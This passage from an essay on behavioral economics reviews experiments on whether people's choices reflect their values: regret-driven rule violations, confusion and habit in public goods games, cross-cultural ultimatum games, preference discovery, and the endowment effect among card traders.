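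About 85% of participants accepted the standard rules. Only about 10% accepted reversed versions, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C, so people weren't agreeing to everything. Yet those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

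The 47% look like mistakes by the participants' own standards. Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that the revised choices are better evidence of what people want, because people can see the rule and its consequences when they make them. This is fair, but pressure to look consistent could also have led participants to revise, as it might have in the markets that eliminated preference reversals. It is also unclear why some participants left the conflict alone. They may have cared little about either answer, or liked the rule in general but wanted an exception.

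Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got a very different result. They left out the absurd reversed rules, which may have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also invited everyone to reconsider, including people who had rejected a rule or had never broken it. And they used gambles that give people a reason to break the rules, such as this pair, in which each column is one possible outcome of the same draw:

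| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the chance of winning €9 is 42% in Gamble 1 and only 38% in Gamble 2, so a rule called dominance requires people to pick Gamble 1. On some draws, however, someone who picked Gamble 1 gets nothing and sees that Gamble 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might therefore pick Gamble 2 while fully understanding the choice. In an earlier experiment with a similar pair, 42% of participants picked the gamble that dominance rules out.

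Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if the person kept violating the rule and later rejected it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional. Dominance was the only rule for which intentional violations did not significantly outnumber mistakes. The study did not include independence, so it doesn't show whether people would defend the common ratio effect in the same way.

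The two experiments suggest that the share of mistakes depends heavily on which rules and gambles researchers choose. A choice that breaks a reasonable-sounding rule isn't necessarily a mistake. Letting people reconsider is still useful in both experiments, because they then either defend or take back some of the choices that were unclear.

### A new task with familiar outcomes

Everyone in these experiments knew what $25 was worth to them, but the task was unfamiliar. Depending on the experiment, they had to find the value of 100 boxes, work down a price list or read a formula off a bag of tickets. Their difficulties are therefore better evidence about how people handle unfamiliar tasks than about how they handle unfamiliar outcomes.

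When Oprea replaced the price list with another standard way of eliciting a valuation, people's answers changed about four times as much as they did when he removed the risk. An observer can test whether a valuation depends on the task by changing the scale. Suppose the scale for the 10% mirror ran from $0 to $5 instead of $0 to $25. Random answers would then average $2.50, the correct value, and the group in which one person in five answers carelessly would no longer seem to overvalue the mirror. If a person's valuation of a lottery also moves with the ends of the scale, at least part of it came from the scale.

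Confusion about a new task can clear up quickly. A short reminder in a red box removed much of the false risk aversion in the riskless tasks and barely changed choices in the risky ones. Someone's first choices can therefore be fairly good evidence of their values if the outcomes are familiar, the instructions are clear, and the observer has checked that the person understood them.

None of this would help much with the expectant father and his stroller. He could fill in a table of weights and prices without error and still not know whether he would enjoy pushing a heavy one. No researcher could build him a mirror of the choice, because nobody knows the right answer for him. His confidence might be more informative than it was in the experiments. Bernheim and colleagues did not count people as suspecting a mistake if they were merely unsure how an outcome would feel, which makes sense for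 small sums of money. For the father, that uncertainty is the main reason to treat his choice as weak evidence of his values, and better instructions will not remove it.

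## Experiments on cooperation: generosity, habit or confusion

Misunderstanding an experiment can make people look generous as well as cautious. Economists have run hundreds of experiments in which people give up money to benefit strangers, and have often concluded that most people care about fairness. The games in these experiments are new to nearly everyone who plays them, so some players may give money because they misread the rules, and others out of a habit of cooperating formed in daily life.

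### The public goods game

Four players each receive 20 units of money. Each decides privately how many units to keep and how many to give to a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total given by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, so each unit a player gives returns 0.4 to her and 0.4 to each of the others. A player who gives g units earns

earnings = 20 − g + 0.4 × (total given by all four)

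| What the players do | A player who gives everything earns | A player who keeps everything earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four keep everything | – | 20 |
| One gives everything, three keep everything | 8 | 28 |
| Three give everything, one keeps everything | 24 | 44 |
| All four give everything | 32 | – |

Each unit given costs the giver a net 0.6 units whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about her own money should give nothing. But the group earns the most if everyone gives everything. People usually start by giving 40 to 50% of their money, and give less as they repeat the game.

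To find out why, many economists use the strategy method, which Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr introduced in 2001. Each participant fills in a table showing how much she would give if the others gave 0 units on average, 1 unit, and so on up to 20. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022) reports that about 60% of people across several continents give more when the others give more. Economists call these people conditional cooperators. On the usual interpretation, they will sacrifice for the group as long as others do their share, and they give less over time because they discover that some players don't.

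Contributions in this game may reflect confusion rather than generosity. A selfish player does best by contributing zero, and nobody can contribute less, so every mistake by a selfish player looks like generosity. If four selfish players in five give nothing and the fifth picks a number from 0 to 20 at random, the average contribution is 2 units. The other rival explanation is habit. Outside the laboratory, people mostly deal with neighbors and colleagues they will meet again, and the habit of cooperating with them may carry over to a game with strangers.

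### Giving to computers

Researchers can separate kindness from confusion by removing the people who could benefit. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, had 20 students play ten rounds in groups of four, while another 32 students each played with three computers. A token given to the shared project returned half its value to each member of the group. The researchers fixed the computers' contributions in advance, told the students that their choices would not affect those contributions, and showed them the computers' total before every decision.

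Students gave 52.8% of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6% when they played with computers. If confusion was equally common in both groups, it accounts for 28.6/52.8, or 54%, of the giving. James Andreoni reached a similar estimate in 1995 by paying players according to rank, so that giving could not increase the group's total earnings.

Between the first and last of the ten rounds, contributions to computers fell from 46% to 14%, while contributions to people fell only from 62% to 51%. On the same assumption, confusion explains about three-quarters of the giving in the first round (46/62) and about a quarter in the last (14/51). Giving declined because players worked out the game, not because they cared less about each other. The last round was therefore a better guide than the first to how much these students cared about each other.

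The experiment was small, and a few students may have given to computers for reasons other than confusion, such as saving the experimenters money or not wanting to appear greedy. But showing students the computers' total may have made the incentives easier to see, in which case Houser and Kurzban underestimated confusion in the ordinary game.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people fill in the strategy-method table for a game with computers. According to results quoted by ZME Science, 50% of the 72 participants gave more when the computers gave more, 21% never gave anything, and the rest followed some other pattern. Earlier experiments had found roughly the same split when people played with each other. Participants who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to give more. In the University of Oxford's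 *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, Burton-Chellew says many of these players seemed to think generosity would make them money.

The 2022 experiment was much larger. All 845 participants filled in the table twice, once for a group of people and once for a group of computers that would give random amounts. Before the computer version they had to click a button confirming that they understood who was in the group.

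| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Gave more when the others gave more | 76% | 69% |
| Never gave anything | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, which is what a well-informed person who cares about fairness should do. Of the 638 who cooperated conditionally with people, 550, or 86%, did the same with computers. Of the 64 participants who saw a table already filled with zeros, 58% changed the entries to give more when the computers gave more, although each change cost them money and took a little effort.

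Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin set a strict standard, since a person who gives a lot to people and a little to computers doesn't count among the 7%. More importantly, we can't tell from the comparison how kind a confused player is. Someone who wrongly believes that matching the others will earn her more money has a reason to match in both versions, whether or not she also cares about fairness. Many players apparently think the project pays off only if enough people contribute, in which case it would be sensible to give when others give. The results therefore show that conditional giving is poor evidence of a concern for fairness, but they don't show that most people lack that concern.

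### Games in which mistakes reduce giving

Because mistakes can only raise a selfish player's contribution in the usual game, some researchers have changed the payoffs so that mistakes lower it. In a 2010 study that appears in Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games*, Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues let players earn the most by giving everything, so selfish and kind players alike should have done so. People gave more than in the usual game, but still not everything. Kümmerli and colleagues suggest that people resist going to either extreme, which would also explain why they seldom give nothing when that pays best. Some players may also have still seen their groupmates as competitors and wanted to beat them.

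Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected ten games of this kind, in which players started by giving 66% on average. They also collected 237 ordinary games with 17,940 players, where contributions started at 49% and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. If players are learning from their own earnings, they should learn faster when those earnings depend more on what they do themselves. For a group of N players in which each unit given returns r to the giver, Burton-Chellew and West measure a player's influence as

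influence = (1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r × (N − 1)]

If we count a player's money as 1, she loses 1 − r by giving it all and can receive at most r × (N − 1) from the others. In the four-player game with r = 0.4, her influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or 33%. With twelve players it is only 0.6/(0.6 + 4.4), or 12%, so the others' choices largely hide the cost of her own giving.

They first tested this on 216 people who put coins into a "black box" and saw what came out, not knowing that the computer had linked them in groups. With an influence of 43%, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. With an influence of 11 or 12%, they ended just above 50%. The familiar decline therefore appeared among people who had no idea that they were helping anyone, but only when they could learn from their earnings.

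In the ordinary games too, contributions fell faster where players had more influence. Influence mattered less when players could see one another's earnings and learn that those who gave less earned more. None of the explanations based on social motives that Burton-Chellew and West tested fitted the data as well. Steady giving in a large group may therefore look like lasting generosity when the players can't tell what giving costs them.

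Their data are averages for whole games, however, so they are better evidence of why giving declines than of how many players care. Other tests of the decline have also produced conflicting results. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated information about a player's own earnings from information about the others' decisions, and again found learning more important. But *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), which compares the standard game with one that gives players limited information, reports that simple learning could not produce the kind of decline usually attributed to disappointed cooperators.

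### The evidence for real cooperation

If people give because they are confused, they should stop once they are better trained. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which participants had to answer every practice question correctly before starting. The researchers then asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the others had given 30 units in total. By this measure, only 2.5% of participants misunderstood the game in the first experiment and 4% in the second.

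These trained participants gave significantly more to people than to computers, and fewer of them treated the two alike than we would expect if confusion explained their giving. The split between conditional cooperators, non-givers and others differed significantly between the human and computer versions. Wang and colleagues think those who still gave to computers may mostly have been following social norms, and conclude that choices in these games do reveal motives.

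In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) had 93 students play in groups of three, with 20 points each. About half of them read an extra paragraph explaining that giving nothing would maximize their own income whatever the others did, that the group would earn most if everyone gave everything, and that a player who gave more than the others would earn less than they did. Of those who read it, 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of those who didn't. When asked for a single contribution, those who read it gave 8.0 points on average and the others gave 9.2, a difference that could easily be chance.

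With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of about 3.8 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a moderate role for confusion. The extra paragraph also didn't significantly raise scores on the comprehension questions, so it may not have taught the students much. Still, if they were only after money, it is hard to see why they would keep giving 40% of theirs just after reading that giving nothing would earn them the most.

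The most informative test on this side, which doesn't rely on a quiz, comes from *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022). It tested whether people who match the others' average contribution almost exactly would keep matching when it made no sense. Besides the standard game, participants played three games in which a player earned most by giving a moderate amount. In one of these, that amount was always 7 tokens out of 20. If the others give 3 on average, a player who matches them earns £16.19, while one who gives 7 earns £16.67 and leaves each of the others £1.60 better off. Giving 3 is worse for everyone, and only someone who matches blindly would do it. If the others give 12, giving 12 instead of 7 costs the player money but helps the group.

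About a quarter of the participants were strong matchers in the standard game. In the other games, most of them matched only where matching helped the group, and otherwise gave the amount that earned them the most. They seem to have understood the payoffs and followed a norm of matching others when it helps the group. This behavior is hard to explain by confusion or by a rule of thumb that ignores incentives. But the evidence covers only about a quarter of the participants, and confusion could still explain much of the looser conditional cooperation, in which people give somewhat more when others do.

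### What a compulsory quiz does

Two published letters dispute the low figures that Wang and colleagues reported. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that in the second experiment 74% of participants got a different question wrong after passing the quiz. That question, from the 2016 experiment, asks whether the amount a player should give to maximize her earnings depends on what the others give, and the correct answer is no.

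Wang and colleagues consider the 2016 question not directly relevant to whether people misunderstand the game. It does test something different from their own question, which states that the others have given 30 units. A player who wrongly believes that her giving will encourage the others to give more in the same round can still answer their question correctly, and then play the real game under that belief. Strømland and colleagues also cite a study by Fosgaard and colleagues in which about 40% of 2,042 participants failed a question much like Wang and colleagues' own, after passing some quiz questions.

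Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that all participants received the heavy training, so we can't tell whether it caused the low error rate. They also think a good test should check whether players know what is best for the group as well as what is best for themselves. A player who doesn't realize that giving helps the others is also confused, and will look selfish as a result.

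Wang and colleagues answered both letters, in *Reply to Strømland et al.* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, by arguing that researchers should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. This is good advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't settle how to interpret the many earlier experiments that gave participants less training.

Another problem with a compulsory quiz is that it may teach people how to play. Someone who has to keep trying until she gets the right answers can learn that the answer is "zero" without understanding why, much as some participants in the lottery experiments corrected their practice answers and then misread the real task. The quiz may also influence people who already understood the game, because after several questions about maximizing their own earnings, they may decide that the experimenters want them to do that.

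An experimenter could separate these effects by giving the quiz to a random half of the participants and having everyone play with both people and computers. If the quiz only removes confusion, giving to computers should drop to almost nothing, and giving to people should drop by about the same amount. If it teaches people that the aim is to make money, giving to people should drop by more than giving to computers does. Wang and colleagues' participants kept giving substantial amounts to computers even after training, so either some confusion remained or they gave out of a habit that understanding didn't remove.

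Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in public good games*, describe an experiment by Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler in which 60% of participants gave to computers under the basic instructions, but only 15% did so when they also had a table of payoffs. The table shows what each choice earns without suggesting that earning is the aim. Most of those who gave without it had therefore probably misread the payoffs. If they had been giving out of a deep habit of cooperating, the table would presumably not have stopped them.

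### Cooperation as a habit

The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues developed the main theory of cooperation as a habit, which they call the social heuristics hypothesis. It holds that people learn to cooperate automatically because cooperating usually benefits them in daily life, where people meet again, return favors and talk about those who don't. In a one-off game with strangers, their first impulse is still to cooperate, and they have to stop and think before they notice that they could gain by keeping the money. The habit should therefore have the most influence on a newcomer's quickest choices.

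Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak presented the first evidence in 2012. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* describes their public goods experiments, in which each member of a group of four received 40 units and the experimenter doubled whatever they gave. People who decided faster gave more. But people also decide quickly when they have a strong preference, so a fast decision isn't necessarily an intuitive one. The researchers therefore put some participants under time pressure, and these participants gave more than others did.

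Later evidence is mixed, and the most careful test went against the hypothesis. Goeschl and Lohse report that Rand's 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies found that intuition raised cooperation by 4.2 percentage points on average, with large differences between studies. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues pooled 21 replications of the time-pressure experiment, all registered in advance. They found little support for the idea that time pressure makes people give more, and concluded that the original result probably came from leaving out participants who missed the deadline.

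Suppose 70 out of 100 players decide quickly and give 12 units on average, while the other 30 decide slowly and give 8. The average for all 100 is 10.8. If an experimenter sets a deadline and excludes the slow players for missing it, the average rises to 12, and the deadline appears to have made people more generous even though nobody gave more.

Goeschl and Lohse's own experiment found the opposite effect. With seven seconds to decide, participants were more likely to give nothing. Each participant also played with computers, and nearly half gave them something. Time pressure didn't increase that share, so it doesn't seem to have made people more confused. Time pressure reduced giving only among participants whose contributions Goeschl and Lohse could confidently interpret as cooperative, so kindness seems to have required some thought from these people. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*,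 which also failed to reproduce the original effect, included games with computers because a machine that gives at random should not trigger a heuristic learned from dealing with people.

People could have cooperative habits even if studies find no effect of time pressure, since a habit can persist after a minute's thought. Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create such habits in the laboratory in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). Participants first played several repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The repeated games usually lasted long enough to make cooperation the better strategy for some participants, but were usually so short for others that betrayal was better. Everyone then played one-off games with strangers, including a public goods game.

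People who came from the long series were more generous, more trusting and more willing to punish selfishness in the new games. The researchers assigned the two histories at random, so the difference cannot reflect values that people brought with them. The difference appeared mostly among people who tended to go with their first answer on a reasoning test, as the theory predicts. Part of it may have come from new beliefs rather than habit. Participants who have just met many cooperative people may reasonably expect the next ones to cooperate too, and those who like to match others will then give more without any change in what they want.

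If habit plays a large part, giving should respond only weakly to how much good it does. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports this weak response among people who play just once. Only 2.8% of them said they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them didn't change the result. But the quiz results give reason to doubt such self-reports, and confusion could also explain the weak response, since players who misread the payoffs would not respond to them either.

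### Games that resemble something at home

Most of these participants were students at Western universities, who have broadly similar habits. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005) ran such games in 15 small-scale societies of hunters, herders and farmers. They mainly used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second player, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

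The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who rarely cooperate outside the family, offered about a quarter of the money on average, and responders almost always accepted. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews and divide each catch by detailed rules, offered more than half. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people also made offers above half, but responders often refused them. Henrich and colleagues connect this to a local custom in which accepting a large gift creates a debt that the giver can call in later.

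The clearest match was among the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya. When the researchers explained the public goods game, the Orma recognized it as harambee, the practice in which households contribute to a community project such as a school. They called it the harambee game and gave generously.

Across the 15 societies, offers were higher where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation beyond the family. Differences in age, sex or wealth within a society predicted little about people's offers. People seem to have interpreted the unfamiliar game by comparing it to something they knew, so an observer who ignored local institutions could easily mistake a difference in customs for a difference in how much people care about strangers.

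### Carried-over norms as errors or values

Wang and colleagues may be right that some people give to computers because they are following a norm. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin reply, in effect, that this explanation doesn't support treating giving as evidence of values. If people cooperate with computers out of habit, the same habit may lead them to cooperate in a one-off game with anonymous strangers, which is nearly as unnatural. Researchers who call giving to computers a reflex can't then call the same behavior toward people a reasoned choice.

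This is a strong objection to inferring people's values directly from their contributions, but it doesn't show that the habit conflicts with those values. A man who absent-mindedly thanks a cash machine has misapplied a rule. He may still care about being polite to people, and would be right to resent anyone who concluded from this that his politeness is empty.

A norm carried over from everyday life usually combines a belief about the situation with a standard for how to act in it, and only the belief can be factually wrong. An Au responder who refuses a generous offer may believe that the giver could later demand something in return. That belief is false in an anonymous game, and if she would take the money once she knew this, her refusal was an error. If she would still refuse because she doesn't want to be someone who takes what she can't repay, her refusal reflects her values.

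Clear information about payoffs removed most of the giving to computers in Ferraro and Vossler's experiment, but Granulo and colleagues' students kept giving to people after reading exactly what it would cost them. The two experiments differed in many ways and the second was small, so they only suggest that giving to computers differs from giving to people. That difference fits the behavior of the strong matchers, who changed what they gave when matching would have helped nobody.

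The same test for the Orma would involve explaining that the money will not build a school and that no neighbor will ever learn who gave. Two herders who had first contributed the same amount might then respond differently. If one takes her contribution back, she had misunderstood the game, whereas one who leaves it in has shown that giving her share matters to her even under these conditions.

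## Experiments and field studies that add experience

An explanation can correct a herder's false belief about where her money goes, but the expectant father can only learn whether he enjoys pushing a heavy stroller by pushing one. To test whether experience changes people's choices, economists have let them repeat a choice, see its results, or trade in a real market for months.

Experience might make a person's choices more consistent, so that the prices she puts on things agree with her choices between them and she answers the same question the same way each time. It might also bring her choices closer to her values. Most experiments measure consistency, because researchers can check it from a record of choices alone. They would need to know what she values to tell whether her choices are getting closer to it.

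### What the discovered preference hypothesis predicts

The main reason to expect both improvements is Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, in which he proposed that people already have coherent preferences and that practice and incentives remove the biases hiding them. Plott was mainly interested in groups. He opens *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* by remarking that economists have mostly cared only about how people behave in markets and committees, not what goes on inside their heads.

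As Sugden recounts, Kahneman replied in the same volume that the hypothesis leaves psychologists only the errors to explain, as if a theory of vision had to explain illusions but not accurate sight. People overestimate distances in fog because blur is one cue they use to judge distance, so the illusion helps show how they judge distances correctly. By the same reasoning, psychologists need to explain an experienced shopper's good choices as much as a newcomer's bad ones.

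The hypothesis is hard to refute unless someone specifies how much experience is enough, because its defenders can blame any failure on too little practice. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, make it easier to test by tracking what a person has already tried. In their models, a person forms a definite preference between two options only after choosing each at least once. A diner may order the fish on Monday and try the curry for the first time on Tuesday without contradicting the hypothesis. But if she then picks the fish over the curry on Wednesday and the curry over the fish on Thursday, her choices contradict the model, because she had already tried both dishes (unless she just wanted a change).

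This is a test of consistency. A diner who orders the fish every night passes it, even if she would like the curry better.

### What a market can teach

People are supposed to learn from repeated markets because their errors cost them money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, work out which errors do. Suppose five people bid for mugs, and the two highest bidders each buy one at the price of the third-highest bid.

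| Bidder | Value of a mug to the bidder | Bid | Result at the price of £5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £4 | £7 | Buys and loses £1 |
| B | £8 | £6 | Buys and gains £3 |
| C | £5 | £5 | Does not buy, misses nothing |
| D | £2 | £4 | Does not buy, misses nothing |
| E | £6 | £3 | Does not buy, misses a gain of £1 |

A and E have reason to change their bids. D would pay twice what a mug is worth to her, but she never discovers her mistake because the price is too high for her to buy. If people correct only the errors that leave them worse off, the market price should eventually reflect the values of the people whose bids set it, but many other bids can stay wrong. Even on this favorable account, an experienced bidder's price is only sometimes good evidence of what she values.

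Bids can also change without any learning, because people move them toward prices they have already seen. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping. D might raise her bid from £4 to nearly £5 because mugs seem to sell for £5, which takes her bid further from her own value of £2.

Shaping, in which people move their bids toward the prices they see, can look like people correcting errors. People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and this gap tends to shrink when they repeat an auction. Many of these auctions set the price at the second-highest bid or the second-lowest selling price. Buyers therefore saw a price above most of their bids, sellers saw one below most of their demands, and the bids and demands moved toward each other. Loomes and colleagues cite an experiment by Knetsch, Tang and Thaler in which ten people at a time traded mugs under this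 rule, and the gap shrank as expected. When the researchers used the ninth price instead of the second, buyers lowered their bids, sellers raised their demands, and the gap grew. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, their bids and demands should not have moved in opposite directions under the two rules.

Loomes and colleagues avoided this problem by using the middle price. They had 175 students buy and sell two bets in groups of five or seven, repeating each auction six times. The P bet offered an 81% chance of £4, and the $ bet a 19% chance of £18. At the end, each student chose between the bets. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank for both bets. In the market prices it was no longer significantly different from zero by the sixth round, as the hypothesis predicts. But preference reversals, in which a student chose one bet and put a higher price on the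 other, were as common as before:

| Students out of 175 who | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet but set a higher selling price for the $ bet | 49 | 42 |
| Chose the $ bet but set a higher selling price for the P bet | 10 | 19 |
| Chose the P bet but offered more for the $ bet | 39 | 41 |
| Chose the $ bet but offered more for the P bet | 10 | 12 |

With selling prices, reversals became less lopsided, but their total rose from 59 to 61. It should have fallen if the students had been correcting errors. There were too few reversals in the market prices for a useful test, so the hypothesis may still hold for the traders who set prices. Practice brought individual students' buying and selling prices closer together, but both still conflicted with their choices. An observer who saw only those prices might have concluded that the students now knew what the bets were worth to them.

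The experiments that did eliminate reversals used harsher lessons. Chu and Chu put people with inconsistent answers through a cycle of trades that lost them money, and those people soon stopped reversing, even with new bets. But Cherry and Shogren found similar effects when they only described such losses with hypothetical examples. People can learn from these examples why inconsistency is dangerous, but not how much they like a bet, so their consistency is weak evidence that they had discovered a preference. In a related experiment, people became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the $ bet. They may have thought this price was the mistake, or lowering it may have been the easiest way to avoid such losses.

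### Seeing how gambles turn out

Practice may help more when people see what their choices lead to. In a laboratory test of Plott's hypothesis, 62 participants chose repeatedly between gambles, and only some saw the outcome after each choice. The researchers estimated how much weight people gave each probability. If the weights are linear, a 10% chance counts a tenth as much as certainty, but most people give small chances more weight than that. The weights moved significantly toward linear among participants who saw the outcomes, but not among those who only repeated the task.

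Van de Kuilen and Wakker found a similar difference in an experiment on the Allais paradox, a violation of expected utility theory that resembles the common ratio effect. Violations became less common only when people received feedback. These results suggest that getting used to the screens and instructions does not change people's minds about risk.

It is less clear that the new choices are closer to their values. Someone who has watched many gambles play out may better understand how rarely a 5% chance comes up. But over 15 plays of such a gamble, there is a 46% chance (0.95^15) of never winning. A person who has never seen a win may stop giving the prize much weight, which would look like progress toward linear weights even if she had only drawn too strong a conclusion from a short run.

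Other tests went against Plott. Sugden recalls that he and his colleagues found violations of expected utility theory that often persisted through repeated, paid experience, sometimes in markets. Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence mixed, which seems fair. Buying and selling prices converge fairly reliably, probability weights converge when people get feedback, and preference reversals often persist.

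### Tastes that people never discover

In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) assume that people have fixed tastes and learn them by consuming things. They show that choices eventually become stable but may not reflect those tastes, even if people learn perfectly from everything they try. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, so people sensibly leave some things untried.

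Suppose a woman knows that bread is worth 65 points to her. She thinks an unfamiliar fruit has a 1 in 5 chance of being worth 75 and a 4 in 5 chance of being worth 50, which averages 55. Trying the fruit once therefore gives her 10 points less than bread on average. If the fruit is worth 75, she gains 10 points each time she buys it instead of bread afterwards, so before she tries it, each later opportunity adds an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. She should try the fruit only if she expects more than five later opportunities to buy it.

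If she expects four, she will keep buying bread. If the fruit is actually worth 75 to her, she will lose 10 points every time it is on sale and never find out. If she had instead overestimated a bad fruit, she would have bought it, disliked it and corrected her mistake. People therefore correct their optimistic errors over time but keep their pessimistic ones. Delaney and colleagues expect less discovery among people who are impatient, cautious, poor or short-lived, and for goods that are rare, expensive or sold only in large quantities.

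This woman's case shows that long practice, even when it produces steady choices, doesn't prove self-knowledge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee for learners whose average regret shrinks to zero doesn't cover her, because her loss from avoiding the fruit never shrinks. New credit card holders are in a better position to learn, because they are charged late fees whether or not they set out to learn about them.

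Delaney and colleagues tested these ideas in an online experiment with 646 people (*Preference Discovery*, 2019). Participants bought bread and ten imaginary fruits. Each unit of bread was worth 65 points and each unit of fruit between 50 and 80, and participants could exchange their points for money. They did not know the fruits' values but saw a rough guess for each, which could be too high or too low. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true value. Since the researchers had set the values, they could measure how steady people's choices were and how close those choices came to the best ones.

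| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every fruit | 16% | 50% |
| Tried every fruit that was worth more than bread | 26% | 58% |
| Average share of the highest possible earnings | 85% | 90% |

Of the people who played 20 rounds, 86% bought nothing new in the last three. Since only 58% had tried every fruit that was better than bread, at least 28% of the group had stopped exploring while still missing something better. This figure probably overstates how often this happens in real life, because people who know a game is about to end have little reason to explore. But people erred in the predicted direction. Their guesses were right on average at the start, but by the twentieth round they undervalued the fruits they still hadn't tried by about 15 points.

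Knowing the values didn't make people fully consistent either. In 21% of their choices, they bought something they had already tried when they knew a better option was available, though the difference was usually small.

These results give an observer a reason to trust some of a person's choices more than others as evidence of what they prefer. If a woman has tried both bread and a fruit and keeps buying the bread, her choice is good evidence that she prefers it. If she has never tried the fruit, refusing it a hundred times is hardly better evidence of her taste than refusing it once. The expectant father may buy a light stroller, find it good enough, and buy light ones for all his children without learning that he would have preferred a heavy one.

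People in this experiment learned a fruit's exact value by buying it, which doesn't happen with real fruit. Another experiment used people's real tastes in music. Researchers had 140 people, mostly university students, choose among four styles 50 times. After each choice, they listened to a one-minute sample and rated it out of ten. Some chose among familiar styles such as rap and classical, and others among traditional music from Africa, America, Asia and Europe. The researchers measured how concentrated each person's choices were by squaring each style's share of those choices and adding up the squares. The result is 0.25 for someone who divides her choices equally and 1 for someone who always picks the same style.

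| Rounds | 1–12 | 13–25 | 26–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, familiar styles | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Concentration, unfamiliar styles | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Average rating, familiar styles | 5.66 | 5.82 | 5.47 |
| Average rating, unfamiliar styles | 5.07 | 4.96 | 4.72 |

Random choices would give an average concentration of about 0.31 over 12 rounds. The listeners with unfamiliar music started slightly below that, as people would if they were deliberately sampling every style. Their choices then settled somewhat, but they didn't enjoy the music more. The later ratings for familiar music suggest that this was partly because people got tired of what they heard most. An observer who looked only at the choices would think people were finding out what they liked, but their ratings didn't show that they were better off for it. The listeners who explored unfamiliar music most didn't enjoy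 it more overall either.

### The endowment effect among traders

In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then let them swap. Of those given a mug, 89% kept it, and 90% of those given chocolate kept theirs. Economists use the term "endowment effect" for this reluctance to part with what one has.

If people followed their tastes, about half of them should have swapped. Suppose 60 in 100 people prefer the mug, and a researcher gives mugs to a random half and chocolate to the rest. Of the 50 people with a mug, 20 would rather have chocolate. Of the 50 with chocolate, 30 would rather have a mug. That makes 50 swaps, and the total would be the same if 90 in 100 preferred the mug. So if far fewer than half swap, the researcher can tell that something other than taste is stopping them, without knowing what anyone prefers.

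For *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List ran this test at sportscard shows, where fans and dealers trade collectible pictures of athletes. He gave people one of two collectors' items at random and offered to swap it for the other. People with very little trading experience swapped about as rarely as Knetsch's participants had, but those who normally made six or more trades a month showed no significant endowment effect. When List brought people back for four sessions a week apart, the effect became weaker but did not disappear.

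However, frequent traders might have been different before they started trading, since people who hate giving things up probably don't take up card trading. List had tried to rule this out with statistics, but the result depended on his modeling assumptions. In a follow-up, List (2011) therefore assigned trading experience at random. In September, he offered a swap to each of 60 visitors to a card show near Chicago who normally made no trades. He then gave half of them about $25 worth of cards to trade, and a ticket in a $500 lottery for each trade they made over the following months. He offered everyone a swap again in December and February, with different items each time.

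| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged to trade | 10% (3 of 30) | 34% (10 of 29) | 55% (16 of 29) |
| Not encouraged | 13% (4 of 30) | 11% (3 of 28) | 21% (6 of 29) |

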